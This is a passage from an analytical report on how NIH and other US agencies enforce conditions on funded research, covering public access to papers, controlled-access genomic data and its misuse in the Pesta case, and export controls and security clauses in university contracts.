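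NIH does not appear to have published a compliance rate for the new rule. GAO found that 87% of about 1.1 million NIH-funded publications from 2015 to 2024 were publicly accessible, but these all predate the rule, and GAO counted papers that were free by any route. Earlier compliance rates are not a fair baseline, because a paper that became free six months after publication met the old condition but would break the new one. The rate could therefore fall even if researchers behaved as before. In January 2026, Upstream's *Does the NIH Intramural Research Program have a paywall problem?* described a paper by NIH's own scientists that readers had to pay for, though its author accepted that one case did not establish a pattern.

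NIH may soon also require preprints, which are public drafts that have not been peer reviewed. On December 3, 2026, its director, Jay Bhattacharya, announced that NIH would propose that all the researchers it supports share their results this way. He wants the public to see findings that journals delay or never publish. The existing hold on funding would be harder to apply to those findings. NIH can detect a missing manuscript because the published article appears in its databases, but a study that nobody writes up leaves no such record.

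## Genomic data: duties to share, limits on use and loss of access

NIH also requires many of the scientists it funds to share genomic data, which record people's DNA and often details of their health. Scientists who reuse these data must agree to keep to a purpose that NIH has approved and to let nobody else see the data, and NIH can suspend their access if they break these conditions. Up to July 2018, NIH counted 38 violations among 42,292 approved requests, but it may have missed some because it rarely looks for them. The most severe penalty it had ever imposed did not end the misuse that led to it.

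### How the two sets of duties work

NIH's first policy on sharing genomic data took effect in January 2008. It covered genome-wide association studies, which compare many people's DNA to find variants linked to a disease or trait, and NIH extended it to DNA sequence data in 2009. *Is the NIH policy for sharing GWAS data running the risk of being counterproductive?*, an early critique, objected that the policy could burden researchers who had started their work independently of NIH and came under its rules only by collaborating with someone NIH funded. A broader policy from NIH (2014) has applied to grant applications since January 2015. It generally exempts studies of fewer than 100 people.

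A researcher who produces human genomic data with NIH money goes through four steps:

1. The researcher includes a plan for sharing the data in the grant application, and may request money to prepare them.
2. Before NIH makes the award, the researcher's institution certifies that sharing is consistent with what participants agreed to. It also lists any limits on later use, such as research on one disease only.
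3. The researcher removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and addresses, and gives each participant a random code. The institution keeps the key.
4. The researcher submits the data to an approved repository, such as NIH's database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP). NIH generally releases them within six months, or when a journal accepts the first paper if that is sooner.

If participants agreed to unrestricted sharing, anyone may download the data. Otherwise they become controlled-access data, which NIH releases only to approved researchers, for an approved purpose and under signed terms. GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025) found that 21 of the 28 repositories of individual human genomic data that NIH maintains or supports restrict access in this way. Getting controlled-access data also takes four steps:

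1. A tenure-track professor or senior scientist describes the intended research and names the colleagues who will use the data.
2. The scientist and an official of the institution sign the terms. They agree to use the data only for the approved research, to share them only with the people named, to make no attempt to identify participants, and to report any breach within 24 hours.
3. An NIH data access committee compares the proposal with the limits that the depositing institution set.
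4. If the committee approves, access lasts for one year. The scientist must then report on progress and either renew or close the project.

The terms also bind scientists who have no NIH grant. NIH cannot withhold grant money from them, but it can take away their access to the data.

### Do researchers deposit their data?

The best available figure comes from a 2013 survey of American life scientists, reported in *Codifying Collegiality* (Pham-Kanter, Zinner and Campbell, 2014). Of the 124 geneticists surveyed who had worked on a genome-wide association study in the previous three years, three-quarters said they had to deposit the data, and 96% of those who had to said they had done so.

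That is encouraging, but the 96% covers only about 93 people, who were reporting on their own conduct. The survey's response rate was 41%, and scientists who had ignored the duty may have been less willing to answer questions about sharing. Pham-Kanter and colleagues also found that scientists who broke sharing policies faced few sanctions. About a third of the scientists who reviewed grant applications gave no weight to the data-sharing plans in them.

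Data sharing in general looks weaker in published articles. *Is useful research data usually shared?* examined 314 genome-wide association studies and found that the proportion that reported making their summary results available rose from 3% in 2010 to 23% in 2017. These figures don't measure compliance with NIH's policy, which concerns the records of individual participants. Authors can also deposit data without mentioning it in the article.

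NIH checks deposits mainly through paperwork. Its program officers use a checklist that includes questions about data sharing to review each funded researcher's annual progress report. Since 2025, researchers have also had to state in that report how they followed their data-sharing plans. A researcher who does not comply could lose funding, as under the rules on public access to papers. But a missing data set is harder to detect than a missing manuscript, because NIH has no equivalent of a journal article to show that the data exist. Researchers are supposed to register each study in dbGaP by the time they start cleaning the data, so NIH could look for registered studies that never led to a deposit, though this would miss researchers who neither registered nor deposited.

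### The violations on record

NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* describes all 38 cases from 2007 to July 2018. In 17 of them, an approved user or a member of the user's team clearly did something the terms forbade. The penalties followed a fairly consistent scale. In 14 of the 17 cases, NIH suspended the user's access for one to six months, after which the user could submit a new request.

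| What the user did | How NIH responded |
|---|---|
| Emailed unencrypted data to other approved users | One-month suspension |
| Put data on a cloud computing service, which the security rules did not then allow | Two-month suspension |
| Did research outside the approved purpose | Three-month suspension, or six months if the research also broke the limits on the data |
| Put data on a sharing site, where three unapproved people downloaded them | Six-month suspension, and the three people destroyed their copies |
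| Published or presented findings too early | Six-month suspension in three cases |
| Gave data to a journal's staff for peer review | The journal and reviewers destroyed the data |

The penalties for early publication look harsh compared with the others. Under the 2008 policy, other scientists could get new data immediately but could not publish findings from them for 12 months, which protected the people who had collected the data. NIH acknowledged that breaking this embargo did not affect participants' protection, yet it imposed the same six-month suspension for early publication as for a leak to three strangers. It dropped the embargo from the 2014 policy because users found the dates hard to track and might break the rule by accident.

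NIH itself caused about a dozen of the 38 violations. In one case, a software bug recorded a committee's refusal as an approval, and the applicant downloaded the data. Committees approved some requests by mistake. NIH staff also mislabeled certain data sets, marking data restricted to nonprofit research as available for general research.

Some of these mistakes caused other researchers to lose work. After NIH put participants from one study into the wrong consent groups, nine approved users had to destroy the data and every analysis they had made with them. In another case, a scientist submitted data from 77 people who had not agreed to broad sharing, and 64 users had to destroy their copies and their work.

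For July 2018 to May 2024, NIH gave GAO information on 40 confirmed violations, 36 of which involved controlled-access data.

| Type of violation, July 2018 to May 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Final publication did not cite the NIH database | 10 |
| Research outside the approved request | 7 |
| Security breach, such as a compromised server | 7 |
| Research that broke limits on later use | 3 |
| Access by unapproved users | 3 |
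| Data still contained identifiers | 3 |
| Other | 7 |

NIH imposed penalties in eight of these 40 incidents (20%), either suspending access or requiring a plan to fix the problem. The rate for serious breaches was probably higher, because the 40 include missing citations, which GAO did not regard as failures of data management or security, and nine incidents that NIH was still investigating in September 2024.

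NIH also seems to have become more lenient toward people who report themselves. Before 2018, it suspended at least three users who had promptly reported their own mistakes, one of them for six months. Later, it often imposed no penalty if a researcher reported a violation and quickly corrected it. This change is sensible because NIH depends on self-reports, and a scientist who expects to lose six months of work may choose not to report a mistake.

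### Why 0.1% is not a violation rate

NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* gives the 38 violations as 0.1% of the 42,292 approved requests. This figure is a poor measure of how often users break the rules.

The 38 incidents include NIH's own errors and seven that arose while scientists were depositing data. Neither kind is a breach by a user whose request NIH had approved. The 17 clear breaches by users would be 0.04% of requests.

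The more serious problem is that NIH counts only the violations it learns about. It learns of them from annual renewal requests, closing reports, users who report themselves, and whistleblowers. GAO found that NIH does not proactively audit whether users encrypt the data or restrict access to the servers that store it. It reviews an institution's security only after it has reason to suspect an incident. A committee reading a progress report may notice a paper on the wrong subject but has no way to detect an extra copy of the data on someone's laptop.

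Nobody knows the true rate of breaches, because NIH has not checked a random sample of users. If NIH learned of one breach in every 50, the 17 known cases would imply 850 in total, or about 2% of approved requests. If it learned of one in two, the rate would be below 0.1%.

The denominator is also uncertain, since one scientist can make many requests. GAO reports about 47,200 requests in fiscal year 2023, of which committees approved around 78%. That would be almost 37,000 approvals in one year, which is hard to reconcile with the total of 92,000 since 2007 that NIH gave a reporter in January 2026. The two figures must be based on different ways of counting requests.

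The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs four smaller repositories, had identified no data security incidents in genomic research as of September 2024. But the center responsible for three of the four relied on researchers to certify their own compliance and report their own breaches, so a count of zero was likely whether or not anyone broke the rules.

GAO recommended in April 2025 that NIH monitor compliance "proactively and comprehensively". NIH agreed, although its officials had told GAO that the volume of research would make comprehensive reviews difficult. A small random audit would avoid that difficulty.

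*Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'* (McIntire, 2026), a *New York Times* article, reports at least 63 incidents since 2007 in which researchers received data improperly or used them for unapproved purposes, or in which data were vulnerable to theft. Adding this figure to NIH's 38 cases and GAO's 40 would almost certainly count many incidents twice, because McIntire drew on government records that cover the same years. McIntire also seems to have left out minor breaches. Without the five embargo incidents and the ten missing citations, the combined NIH and GAO total falls from 78 to exactly 63, though the match may be a coincidence.

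### The Pesta case

The same investigation gives the fullest public account of deliberate misuse. It concerns Bryan Pesta, then a management professor at Cleveland State University, and draws on emails and court records from a lawsuit he later brought against the university.

In April 2018, Pesta asked NIH for data from the Philadelphia Neurodevelopmental Cohort, a study of about 9,500 children. He wrote that he was researching sex differences in brain size and cognitive ability. A month earlier, John Fuerst, a graduate student who worked with him, had emailed that this topic would be "a sneaky way" to get data for studying racial differences in intelligence. The group didn't expect NIH to approve a study of racial differences. NIH granted the request. Pesta and Fuerst analyzed the data on a computer in Pesta's home, and Pesta uploaded the data, without NIH's permission, to a foreign DNA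 laboratory to estimate the children's skin color.

In August 2019, Pesta, Fuerst and two others published a paper arguing that genes probably explained differences in intelligence between racial groups. Other scientists objected that it neglected environmental explanations. Its only measure of the families' social and economic position was the parents' education, so it could not account for differences in income, for example.

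NIH told Pesta in September 2019 to stop all work with the Philadelphia data, and began to investigate. About a year later, with the investigation still open, it approved his request for a second data set, from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which follows more than 11,000 children. NIH did not answer when McIntire asked why. It has several data access committees, so one may not have known about another's open case. An automatic hold on new requests from anyone under investigation would have prevented the approval with almost no effort.

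In 2021, NIH accused Pesta of misusing the Philadelphia data. It barred him from its repositories for three years, the heaviest penalty it had ever imposed. He had not yet published anything based on the ABCD data. Cleveland State fired him in 2022. He sued, but a federal judge dismissed the case, finding that the university had fired him for misconduct with restricted data and not for the content of his research. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 2025. Pesta denies misleading NIH and defends his work as scientifically sound.

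Fuerst and his colleagues kept publishing papers after the suspension and, according to McIntire, have continued to cite the ABCD data, including in a 2024 book that mentions the study about 200 times. Fuerst's co-authors have included a professor at a Russian state university and a freelance researcher in China, neither of whom was eligible for access. In all, the group has used the two data sets in at least 16 papers.

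### What loss of access cannot undo

Suspending someone's access stops them from downloading more data but does not remove the data they already have. Pesta told university investigators that he had destroyed his copy as NIH instructed, but he could not say for certain whether Fuerst had made another from the computer in his home. NIH often writes in its case summaries that it "requested, and confirmed" destruction, but in most cases it can only take the user's word. NIH acknowledged in its 2014 policy that some of the data it has distributed cannot be retrieved, even when a participant withdraws consent.

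The threat of suspension also deters only people who have access or hope to get it. Pesta's collaborators were ineligible for the ABCD data, so NIH had no access to withdraw. They could publish on personal websites or in journals outside the mainstream, where NIH has little influence. The university could do more to Pesta than NIH could because it employed him, but not everyone who obtains a copy of the data has an employer that would act on misuse.

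NIH also cannot remove findings from circulation. A post on X containing one of the group's charts, which cited the ABCD Study as its source, received 670,000 views. Families who had enrolled their children in the study could not withdraw consent to research they had never heard of. The study's leaders decided not to tell them about the misuse because they feared it would do more harm than good, and several families learned of it from the newspaper.

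The case also helps explain why NIH's violation count is probably too low. NIH began its investigation only after the 2019 paper appeared, and a more cautious group could have used the data without publishing. Emil Kirkegaard, a blogger in Denmark and a co-author of that paper, had written in an email that data were useful even for unpublished analyses, because they let the group test its beliefs in private. A committee reviewing progress reports would find no evidence of that kind of misuse.

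NIH now requires anyone who wants the ABCD data to complete training on responsible use and pass a test. This may reduce honest mistakes, but people who set out to mislead NIH usually know the rules already. NIH also narrowed one of the limits on use shortly after President Trump took office in 2025, when it removed skin color, ancestry and ethnicity from its description of "stigmatizing research" in the guidelines for a large genetic database.

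### Keeping the data on a monitored platform

NIH gives up most of its control over a data file when a scientist downloads it. Its All of Us Research Program, which collects DNA, health records and surveys from volunteers across the United States, avoids this by having researchers analyze the data inside a cloud platform. By June 2026 the program had made data from more than 747,000 participants available, according to NIH (2026).

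| | Repositories that allow downloads | All of Us platform |
|---|---|---|
| Where analysis takes place | On the user's own systems | On the program's cloud platform |
| How NIH checks use | Annual reports, and investigations after a suspected breach | Continuous monitoring and random compliance audits |
| What triggers an alert | A self-report, a whistleblower or a suspicious publication | Unauthorized access from abroad, or movement of a large amount of data |
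| What a suspended user keeps | Any copy the user does not destroy | In principle, only results already taken off the platform |

The platform also bars researchers from publishing results that correspond to fewer than 20 participants. Suspension is a much stronger penalty here, since a user who loses access can no longer run any analysis. The random audits could also be used to estimate how often users break the rules, because they don't rely on users to report their own violations.

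Someone who lied about a project's purpose could still get access to such a platform. But the program could compare the analyses a user ran with the project the user had described, even if the user published nothing. Pesta would also have found it much harder to let a colleague work on the data at home or to send the data to a laboratory abroad.

These advantages depend on the data staying on the platform. In 2025, the inspector general of NIH's parent department audited the program's data center and made five recommendations, according to the trade publication Digital Health Insights. One was to add a technical or equivalent control to prevent downloads of restricted data. The lack of such a control is a serious gap, since preventing downloads is the main reason to have such a platform. The program's alerts might catch someone moving a large file, but by then the person may already have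 a copy.

The audit also recommended that NIH tighten controls on staff who work abroad, reassess the system's risk, formally communicate the national security risks of genomic data, and update its documents on how quickly staff must fix security flaws. NIH accepted all five of the audit's recommendations and reported that it had improved its monitoring of high-risk behavior. The audit weakens the case for this platform, but a faulty download control is easier to fix than a system with no way to recover its data.

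CDC has stricter controls on some of its genomic data. Researchers who want restricted data from its national health survey must work at a secure location, and CDC does not release results that stray from the approved question or could identify someone. It approved only 12 requests for the survey's genomic data between fiscal year 2018 and GAO's review. The strict rules may have discouraged requests, or few researchers may have wanted the data.

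### Tighter rules since 2024

Since 2024, NIH has tightened its rules mostly in response to worries about foreign governments. In February 2024, President Biden issued an executive order to keep Americans' bulk sensitive data, including genomic data, away from "countries of concern". The Justice Department later identified these as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela.

| Date | Change |
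|---|---|
| April 2024 | NIH tells its committees to reject new requests from countries of concern |
| January 25, 2025 | New and renewed access agreements begin to require a stricter computer security standard |
| April 4, 2025 | NIH bars institutions in those countries from all its controlled-access repositories |
| September 24, 2025 | NIH issues security standards for the repositories themselves and a policy on human biological specimens |
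| December 17, 2025 | NIH proposes to require controlled access for more kinds of data |

#### The bar on countries of concern

About 3,300 of the requests in fiscal year 2023, or 7%, came from countries of concern, almost all from China. Committees had approved these at about the same rate as other requests. NIH officials told GAO that a small number of requests had raised doubts about who was really making them. They also said NIH lacked the staff to review so many requests closely and would probably have to reject many of them anyway. At first, researchers in these countries who already had approval could still apply to renew it. NIH later prohibited access by any institution in these countries, including those in Hong Kong and Macau.

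The Justice Department's rule on sensitive data exempts transactions under federal grants and agreements, but NIH used its own terms of access and funding to restrict sharing there as well. Morrison Foerster's *NIH Adopts Bulk Sensitive Data Policy Beyond DOJ Rule Requirements* (2025) adds that companies relying on an exemption from the specimens policy must document what they shared and give NIH the records on request.

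FDD, a think tank that focuses on national security, supports these restrictions as a way to keep China from using American repositories to advance its economic and military ambitions (FDD, 2026). According to NIH officials, none of the 40 violations recorded between 2018 and 2024 involved a country of concern. That is weak reassurance, because an intelligence service would not report its own violations and would have no reason to publish its findings.

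The bar also depends on NIH's identity checks. McIntire reports that in 2024 a researcher in China obtained the ABCD data by faking an affiliation with an American university. NIH says it has since made changes to prevent this, and its account of its security program describes stronger identity checks through services such as Login.gov. Those checks address faked affiliations more directly than a rule about where an applicant's institution is located.

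#### The security standard

The standard, NIST SP 800-171, applies to the computers on which approved users store and analyze the data. The University of Maryland, Baltimore tells its researchers that the standard applies whether or not NIH funds their work. Since each approval lasts one year, every active agreement should have included the standard by the end of January 2026.

The standard adds many duties but still relies largely on trust. *Summary of Recent Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025), from COGR, an association of research universities, explains that researchers must attest that their institution's systems comply. ABCD Study's *NIST Update* (2025) also pointed users to guidance on submitting a plan of action in place of fully implemented controls. NIH asked GAO to mention the new standard in its report. GAO did so but kept its recommendation that NIH monitor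 compliance, because stricter commitments still need to be checked.

Better security could prevent some of the known violations, such as the seven in GAO's count that involved compromised servers and similar failures. It would do little to prevent research outside the approved purpose, which is at least as common. Pesta's home computer would presumably have failed the security standard, but enforcing the standard would have depended on him disclosing that he used it.

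### What the tighter rules cost

Universities have found the security standard expensive to meet, and some research has stopped while they try. In October 2025, Wake Forest University's medical researchers lost access to dbGaP and other controlled-access repositories because the university could not yet comply. According to Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025), more than 25 internal teams were working through 110 controls. The university had already been working toward the standard, but NIH's updated rules forced it to move faster. The loss of access was not a penalty for a violation, but it affected researchers in the same way as a suspension.

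CASC (2026), which represents academic computing centers, told NIH that the standard suits ordinary office systems and their cloud equivalents, but its members have struggled to build high-performance computing systems that meet the letter of the controls. More and more researchers are asking to use such systems. CASC asked NIH to state which protections it wants at each stage of work with the data. Otherwise, universities may have to choose between keeping genomic data off their most powerful machines and attesting to controls that do not quite suit those machines.

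These accounts show that the rules have delayed projects, but not how many or for how long. Institutions that struggle to comply are also more likely to complain than those that complied easily. NIH could learn more by comparing the number of researchers who renewed their access before and after the standard applied to them. Small institutions would deserve separate attention because they have fewer staff to meet the 110 controls.

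NIH's draft policy of December 2025 would extend controlled access to much more research. The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists challenge NIH's proposed human-data access policy* reports that the policy covers genomic data, several related kinds of data, and images of the face or head. Researchers who share such data would have to review every request, verify each requester's identity, apply strict security standards and restrict access from countries of concern. NIH cites GAO's recommendation on monitoring as one reason for the change.

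FABBS (2026), a federation of behavioral and brain science associations, objects that the draft treats every data set as a threat to national security. It argues that few NIH-funded data sets are that sensitive, and that institutions already protect participants by removing identifiers and having ethics boards review research. The first point is a good argument for matching security to risk. The second is weaker, because NIH itself accepts that people can sometimes be identified from genomic data without names, and because the group around Pesta did not need to identify anyone to misuse the children's data.

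Two research ethics organizations, PRIM&R and AAHRPP, cited the ABCD misuse in their joint comments on the draft. The case is a fair reason for NIH to do more, but it offers only limited support for this proposal, because the data were already under controlled access and NIH had reviewed and approved Pesta's requests. Checking what users do after approval would have been more likely to expose him than putting more data behind the same kind of review.

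NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) contains the responses to the consultation, which closed on March 18, 2026. NIH does not appear to have issued a final policy by early December. Some universities are tightening their own procedures. In October, UCLA announced that it would review the data its researchers share with certain foreign countries, according to Daily Bruin's *UCLA to limit data sharing with ‘countries of concern’* (2026).

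## Export controls and security clauses in funded research

NIH sets its own limits on who may see genomic data and decides what happens to scientists who break them. Export controls, by contrast, are general laws that apply to every American company. Universities are exempt from most of them as long as their research is open, but they can lose that exemption if they accept limits on what they may publish or who may join a project. Courts have sent at least two people to prison for exporting technology from government-backed research, and two universities have paid a total of more than $2 million over computer security in federal contracts. These cases are few, but none of the penalties depended on the funding agency cutting off an award.

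### How export law enters a research award

Two departments run the main export controls. The State Department licenses exports of weapons and related technical data, which it lists in the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of less sensitive military items and of "dual-use" items, such as lasers and computers, which have both civilian and military uses.

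If a professor shows controlled technology to a foreign student in Ohio, the law treats this as an export to the student's home country, even though nothing has left the United States. Such a "deemed export" can happen through a document, a conversation or a glimpse of a design, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2020). The Commerce Department looks only at the student's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the State Department also considers earlier nationalities.

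American universities had more than 1.2 million foreign students in 2018, 44% of them in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Most can work in laboratories without a license because of the fundamental research exclusion, which leaves research meant for open publication largely outside export controls. The government-wide policy behind it is National Security Decision Directive 189, issued by the Reagan administration in 1985 and still in force. Its basic idea is that the government should classify the research it needs to keep secret and leave other results open.

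Whether a project qualifies depends partly on what the researchers have agreed to. Commerce's definition covers research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, provided that the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. State's definition leaves out research under "specific U.S. government access and dissemination controls". One clause in a contract can therefore change the legal position of everyone in the laboratory:

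1. The university signs a contract under which the agency must approve each paper, or which bars foreign nationals from the project.
2. The project no longer counts as fundamental research.
3. The university must check the project's technology against the State and Commerce lists.
4. If the technology is on a list, the university may need a license before a foreign student can see it. Otherwise it must keep the student out.

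Losing the exclusion does not by itself make research controlled. A study of medieval farming would need no license even if the funding agency insisted on approving the papers. But for a project on drones or advanced sensors, the clause can determine whether a doctoral student from China may take part.

Universities obtain few export licenses. The State Department approved 469 of their applications from 2014 to 2018 and the Commerce Department approved 504, together fewer than 200 a year. That is less than one a year for each of the 292 universities that, by GAO's count, spent more than $15 million a year on research. The low number suggests that universities rely heavily on the exclusion, although it would also be low if many had failed to apply for licenses they needed.

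The exclusion is also limited to information, so a scientist who can freely publish a paper about a virus may still need a license to mail a sample of it abroad. It does not automatically cover controlled technology that a laboratory brings into a project and does not intend to publish.

### Clauses that universities try to remove

Universities have complained for more than twenty years that agencies place such restrictions on research that should be open. The fullest evidence comes from two surveys by the Association of American Universities (AAU) and COGR, an association of research universities. The first, the AAU/COGR Task Force's *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2004), analyzed 138 cases of restrictive language in awards. In 105 of them, the agency or company had proposed to restrict publication, and most of the other 33 involved limits on foreign nationals.

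DFARS 252.204-7000, a clause in the Defense Department's purchasing rules, accounted for 47 of the 138. It prohibits a contractor from releasing unclassified information about its work unless the release meets certain criteria, such as being approved. That restriction is reasonable for a company building a missile, but in a university contract it can turn open research into controlled research without anyone having decided that the subject is sensitive.

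The second survey, COGR and AAU's *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008), argued that clauses of this sort appeared to contradict Directive 189. Slides from COGR give the outcomes for what adds up to 180 clauses:

| Outcome by late May 2008 | Number | Share of the 138 settled cases |
|---|---|---|
| University negotiated acceptable wording | 84 | 61% |
| University accepted the clause as proposed | 38 | 28% |
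| University rejected it outright | 16 | 12% |
| Still under negotiation | 42 | – |

Negotiation usually worked, which suggests that agencies and their contractors had included many of these clauses out of habit rather than need. But universities accepted more than a quarter of the settled clauses unchanged, and some of those projects presumably lost the exclusion. Outright rejections rose only from 15 to 16 between the surveys, although the number of reported clauses rose by 30%. COGR attributed the increase to new forms of restriction and said the Defense Department was still the main source, both directly and through companies that passed its terms down to university subcontractors.

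The surveys cannot show how common restrictive clauses were. In the second, 20 universities reported the clauses they found troublesome, and neither survey gives the total number of awards its participants received. AAU and COGR were also gathering evidence for a campaign, which had some success. In June 2008 the Defense Department told its agencies not to restrict the results of unclassified basic and applied research unless a statute, regulation or executive order required it. According to AAU, the survey was part of the reason.

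The department repeated the message in 2010, and in 2013 it amended the clause to exempt projects that a contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research. Universities now try to get that determination before they sign. *Federal Clauses that May be Problematic*, a guide from the University of Texas at El Paso, lists the lack of written certification as a reason for concern.

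Officials at four of the nine universities that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) visited for its 2020 report said that Department of Defense officials interpreted the export rules inconsistently or misunderstood fundamental research. University associations said that publication restrictions were becoming more common. Part of the explanation is that program officers, who know the science, describe the project, but contracting officers write the award and may add restrictions afterwards. The department planned a checklist to help program officers recognize fundamental research, but GAO thought this inadequate because it did nothing to educate the contracting officers. The department did not require either group to take its training on export controls. It agreed to take further steps.

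When negotiation fails, a university can refuse the money or accept the restriction and isolate the work. Some universities accept contracts only for fundamental research, so they can lose an award they have already won if it comes with an unexpected clause. Others require internal approval. Material collected by the University of Maryland Senate shows that at Michigan, a researcher's department chair and dean must both agree to a publication restriction. Another university in the collection will not sign a contract for export-controlled work without a technology control plan, which sets out how the project will keep controlled material from people who are not allowed to see it.

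Universities often house large defense programs in a separate laboratory, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Penn State's Applied Research Laboratory. This lets the rest of the campus stay open, but it is expensive and makes sense only for a university with a steady supply of restricted work. It also does not guarantee compliance, as Penn State's settlement over computer security suggests.

### How much the government checks

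Nobody has measured how often universities break export rules. GAO compared the policies of the nine universities it reviewed with the elements that State and Commerce consider necessary for good compliance, and found that seven generally matched. The weaknesses were in risk assessments, training, internal audits and compliance manuals. The comparison is useful evidence about how universities manage compliance, but GAO did not check whether they carried out the practices they described, and nine universities cannot represent the whole country.

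Government visits are too rare to fill the gap. The State Department's licensing office visited three universities from 2015 to 2019, and the office that advises exporters at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) visited two from 2013 to 2019. BIS's enforcement staff also make visits. In 2022 GAO found that Commerce had not identified any risk factors for choosing which universities to contact, while the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security each used only one.

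Some of the government's advice was also poor. One association official told GAO that in 2015 the FBI had asked universities to report researchers who published in international journals or attended conferences abroad, and graduate students who worked in laboratories late at night. Most people in a successful science department do at least one of these things. The FBI later worked with a university group to write better material.

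### The professor who went to prison

John Reece Roth is the clearest example of a researcher who broke the export terms of a funded project. He was a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee and part owner of a small company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies. In 2004 the Air Force hired the company to develop plasma devices that could help steer small military drones, with Roth as a consultant. He later signed a subcontract acknowledging that the second phase was subject to export controls. Both the contract and the subcontract barred foreign nationals from the project.

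Roth nevertheless proposed to use two of his graduate students, one American and one Chinese. After his business partner objected, they agreed that the American would handle controlled data at the company while the Chinese student, Xin Dai, worked at the university without it. But Dai eventually gained access to the project's weekly reports, and he and an Iranian student both had access to a device built to test the technology.

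When Roth wanted the Iranian student to take Dai's place, the company resisted, and Roth turned to the university for support. An administrator sent him to its export control officer, Robin Witherspoon. She concluded that the data were controlled and warned him not to take anything from the second phase to China, where he was about to lecture. In May 2006 he took a printed weekly report to China anyway, along with controlled files on a laptop and a flash drive. Nobody opened the files during the trip, but he had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email account.

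A jury convicted Roth in September 2008 of conspiracy, 15 illegal exports and one count of wire fraud for depriving the university of his honest services. He received 48 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*.

Roth made two main arguments on appeal. He said the data did not concern a military item, because the tests planned during his time on the project would have used commercially available aircraft. He also said the government had to prove he knew the material was on the Munitions List. Writing for a federal appeals court in *United States v. Roth*, Judge Martin (2011) rejected both arguments. The project's goal was a military drone, and the controls applied to every stage of the research leading to it. On intent, the government had to prove only that Roth knew his conduct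 was unlawful.

This standard still allows for honest mistakes. The trial judge had told the jury not to convict Roth if he had only been negligent or had sincerely believed his conduct was lawful. Roth could not easily claim either, because his business partner and the export officer had both warned him, and he had signed a document saying the work was controlled. A scientist who misread an ambiguous clause would be much harder to prosecute.

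The contract mattered mainly as evidence of what Roth knew. He went to prison for violating the Arms Export Control Act. Breaking the contract alone would have risked at most a lawsuit or the loss of the work. A university's own compliance staff can also contribute a great deal to enforcement. Witherspoon could not stop Roth from boarding the plane, but her warnings made it very hard for him to claim ignorance.

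In a later case, Jonathan Soong, an employee of the government contractor Universities Space Research Association, was sentenced to 20 months in prison for exporting US Army-developed aeronautics software to a Chinese university on the Commerce Department's list of restricted organizations. The association had reported him, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute it. Baker Botts' *Justice Department Declines Prosecution of U.S. Contractor for Export Control Violations* says this was only the second time the department had done so under its updated policy on self-disclosure. The policy gives institutions a strong reason to report violations by their employees, who can still be prosecuted.

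### Universities that shipped things without a license

The best-known penalties against universities themselves concern ordinary shipments that breached export controls. The universities would have needed the same licenses whatever the terms of their research awards, and even if they had paid for the work themselves.

| University | What it sent abroad | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UMass Lowell, 2013 | Items that normally need no license, to Pakistan's space agency | Settlement with the Commerce Department |
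| Princeton, 2021 | 37 shipments of animal pathogen strains and related material, worth about $27,000 | $54,000 penalty and two audits |
| Indiana, 2024 | 42 shipments of genetically modified fruit flies, worth about $580 | No fine, but duties to train staff and warn other universities |

UMass Lowell's mistake was shipping to a restricted customer without a license. The Commerce Department had put the Pakistani agency on its list of restricted organizations in 1998 over missile work, so even uncontrolled equipment needed a license. As the University of Louisville (2013) told its researchers, they should check the recipient's name against the government's lists before any international shipment.

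Princeton's scientists sent their material to other research institutions between 2013 and 2018, including some in Canada, Britain and Japan. *Universities Beware* (2021), by the law firm BCLP, notes that the export rules cover genetic material from listed pathogens even when it cannot cause disease, and that they cover more items than the rules of the agencies biologists usually deal with. A laboratory could easily miss this. Princeton reported the shipments itself, according to BIS's *Princeton University Resolves Allegations of Export Law Violations with Administrative Settlement* (2021). The fine was double the value of the goods, or about $1,460 a shipment. Future export licenses depended on Princeton meeting the settlement's other terms, including audits, which may have mattered more than the fine.

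Indiana University runs a center that supplies fruit flies to laboratories around the world. From 2017 to 2021 it sent flies carrying part of the gene for ricin, a poison, to 30 institutions in 16 countries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US University Dodges Fine After Disclosing Export Violations to BIS*. The flies were harmless. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could have fined the university up to $364,992 for each of the 42 violations, or about $15.3 million in total (BIS 2024). It imposed no fine because the university had reported the shipments, cooperated and corrected the problem. Indiana admitted the conduct and had to give two presentations about it. BIS could have restricted the university's exports if it had broken the rules again within a year.

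Both universities came forward, so self-disclosure alone cannot explain why only one paid. Indiana's shipments were worth much less, and in 2022 BIS had adopted a policy on when to settle cases without a fine. The cases still give universities a good reason to report mistakes. BIS has also published a note for universities on trends in self-disclosure, according to Compliance Week's *BIS issues export control guidance to academic research institutions*.

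Self-disclosure makes the number of known cases hard to interpret, however, because a university with a careful compliance office is more likely to appear in BIS's press releases than one that never looks for its mistakes. The leniency may not last, either. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes rising penalties for exporters in general and a slowdown in government training.

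### Security clauses and the False Claims Act

Defense contracts can also require a university to protect its computers in specific ways. The main clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, applies to contractors that handle certain sensitive but unclassified defense information. They must follow NIST SP 800-171, the standard that NIH later adopted for genomic data, and report cyber incidents to the Defense Department. A project that remains fundamental research should involve little or no such information, so a university that negotiates restrictions out of a contract may also avoid most of these duties.

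Defense contractors have had to meet the standard since 2017. They score their own systems, with 110 as the top score, and submit the result. A contractor that falls short must have a plan with dates for fixing the gaps. Until recently, the department seldom checked these scores itself and relied on contractors' honesty.

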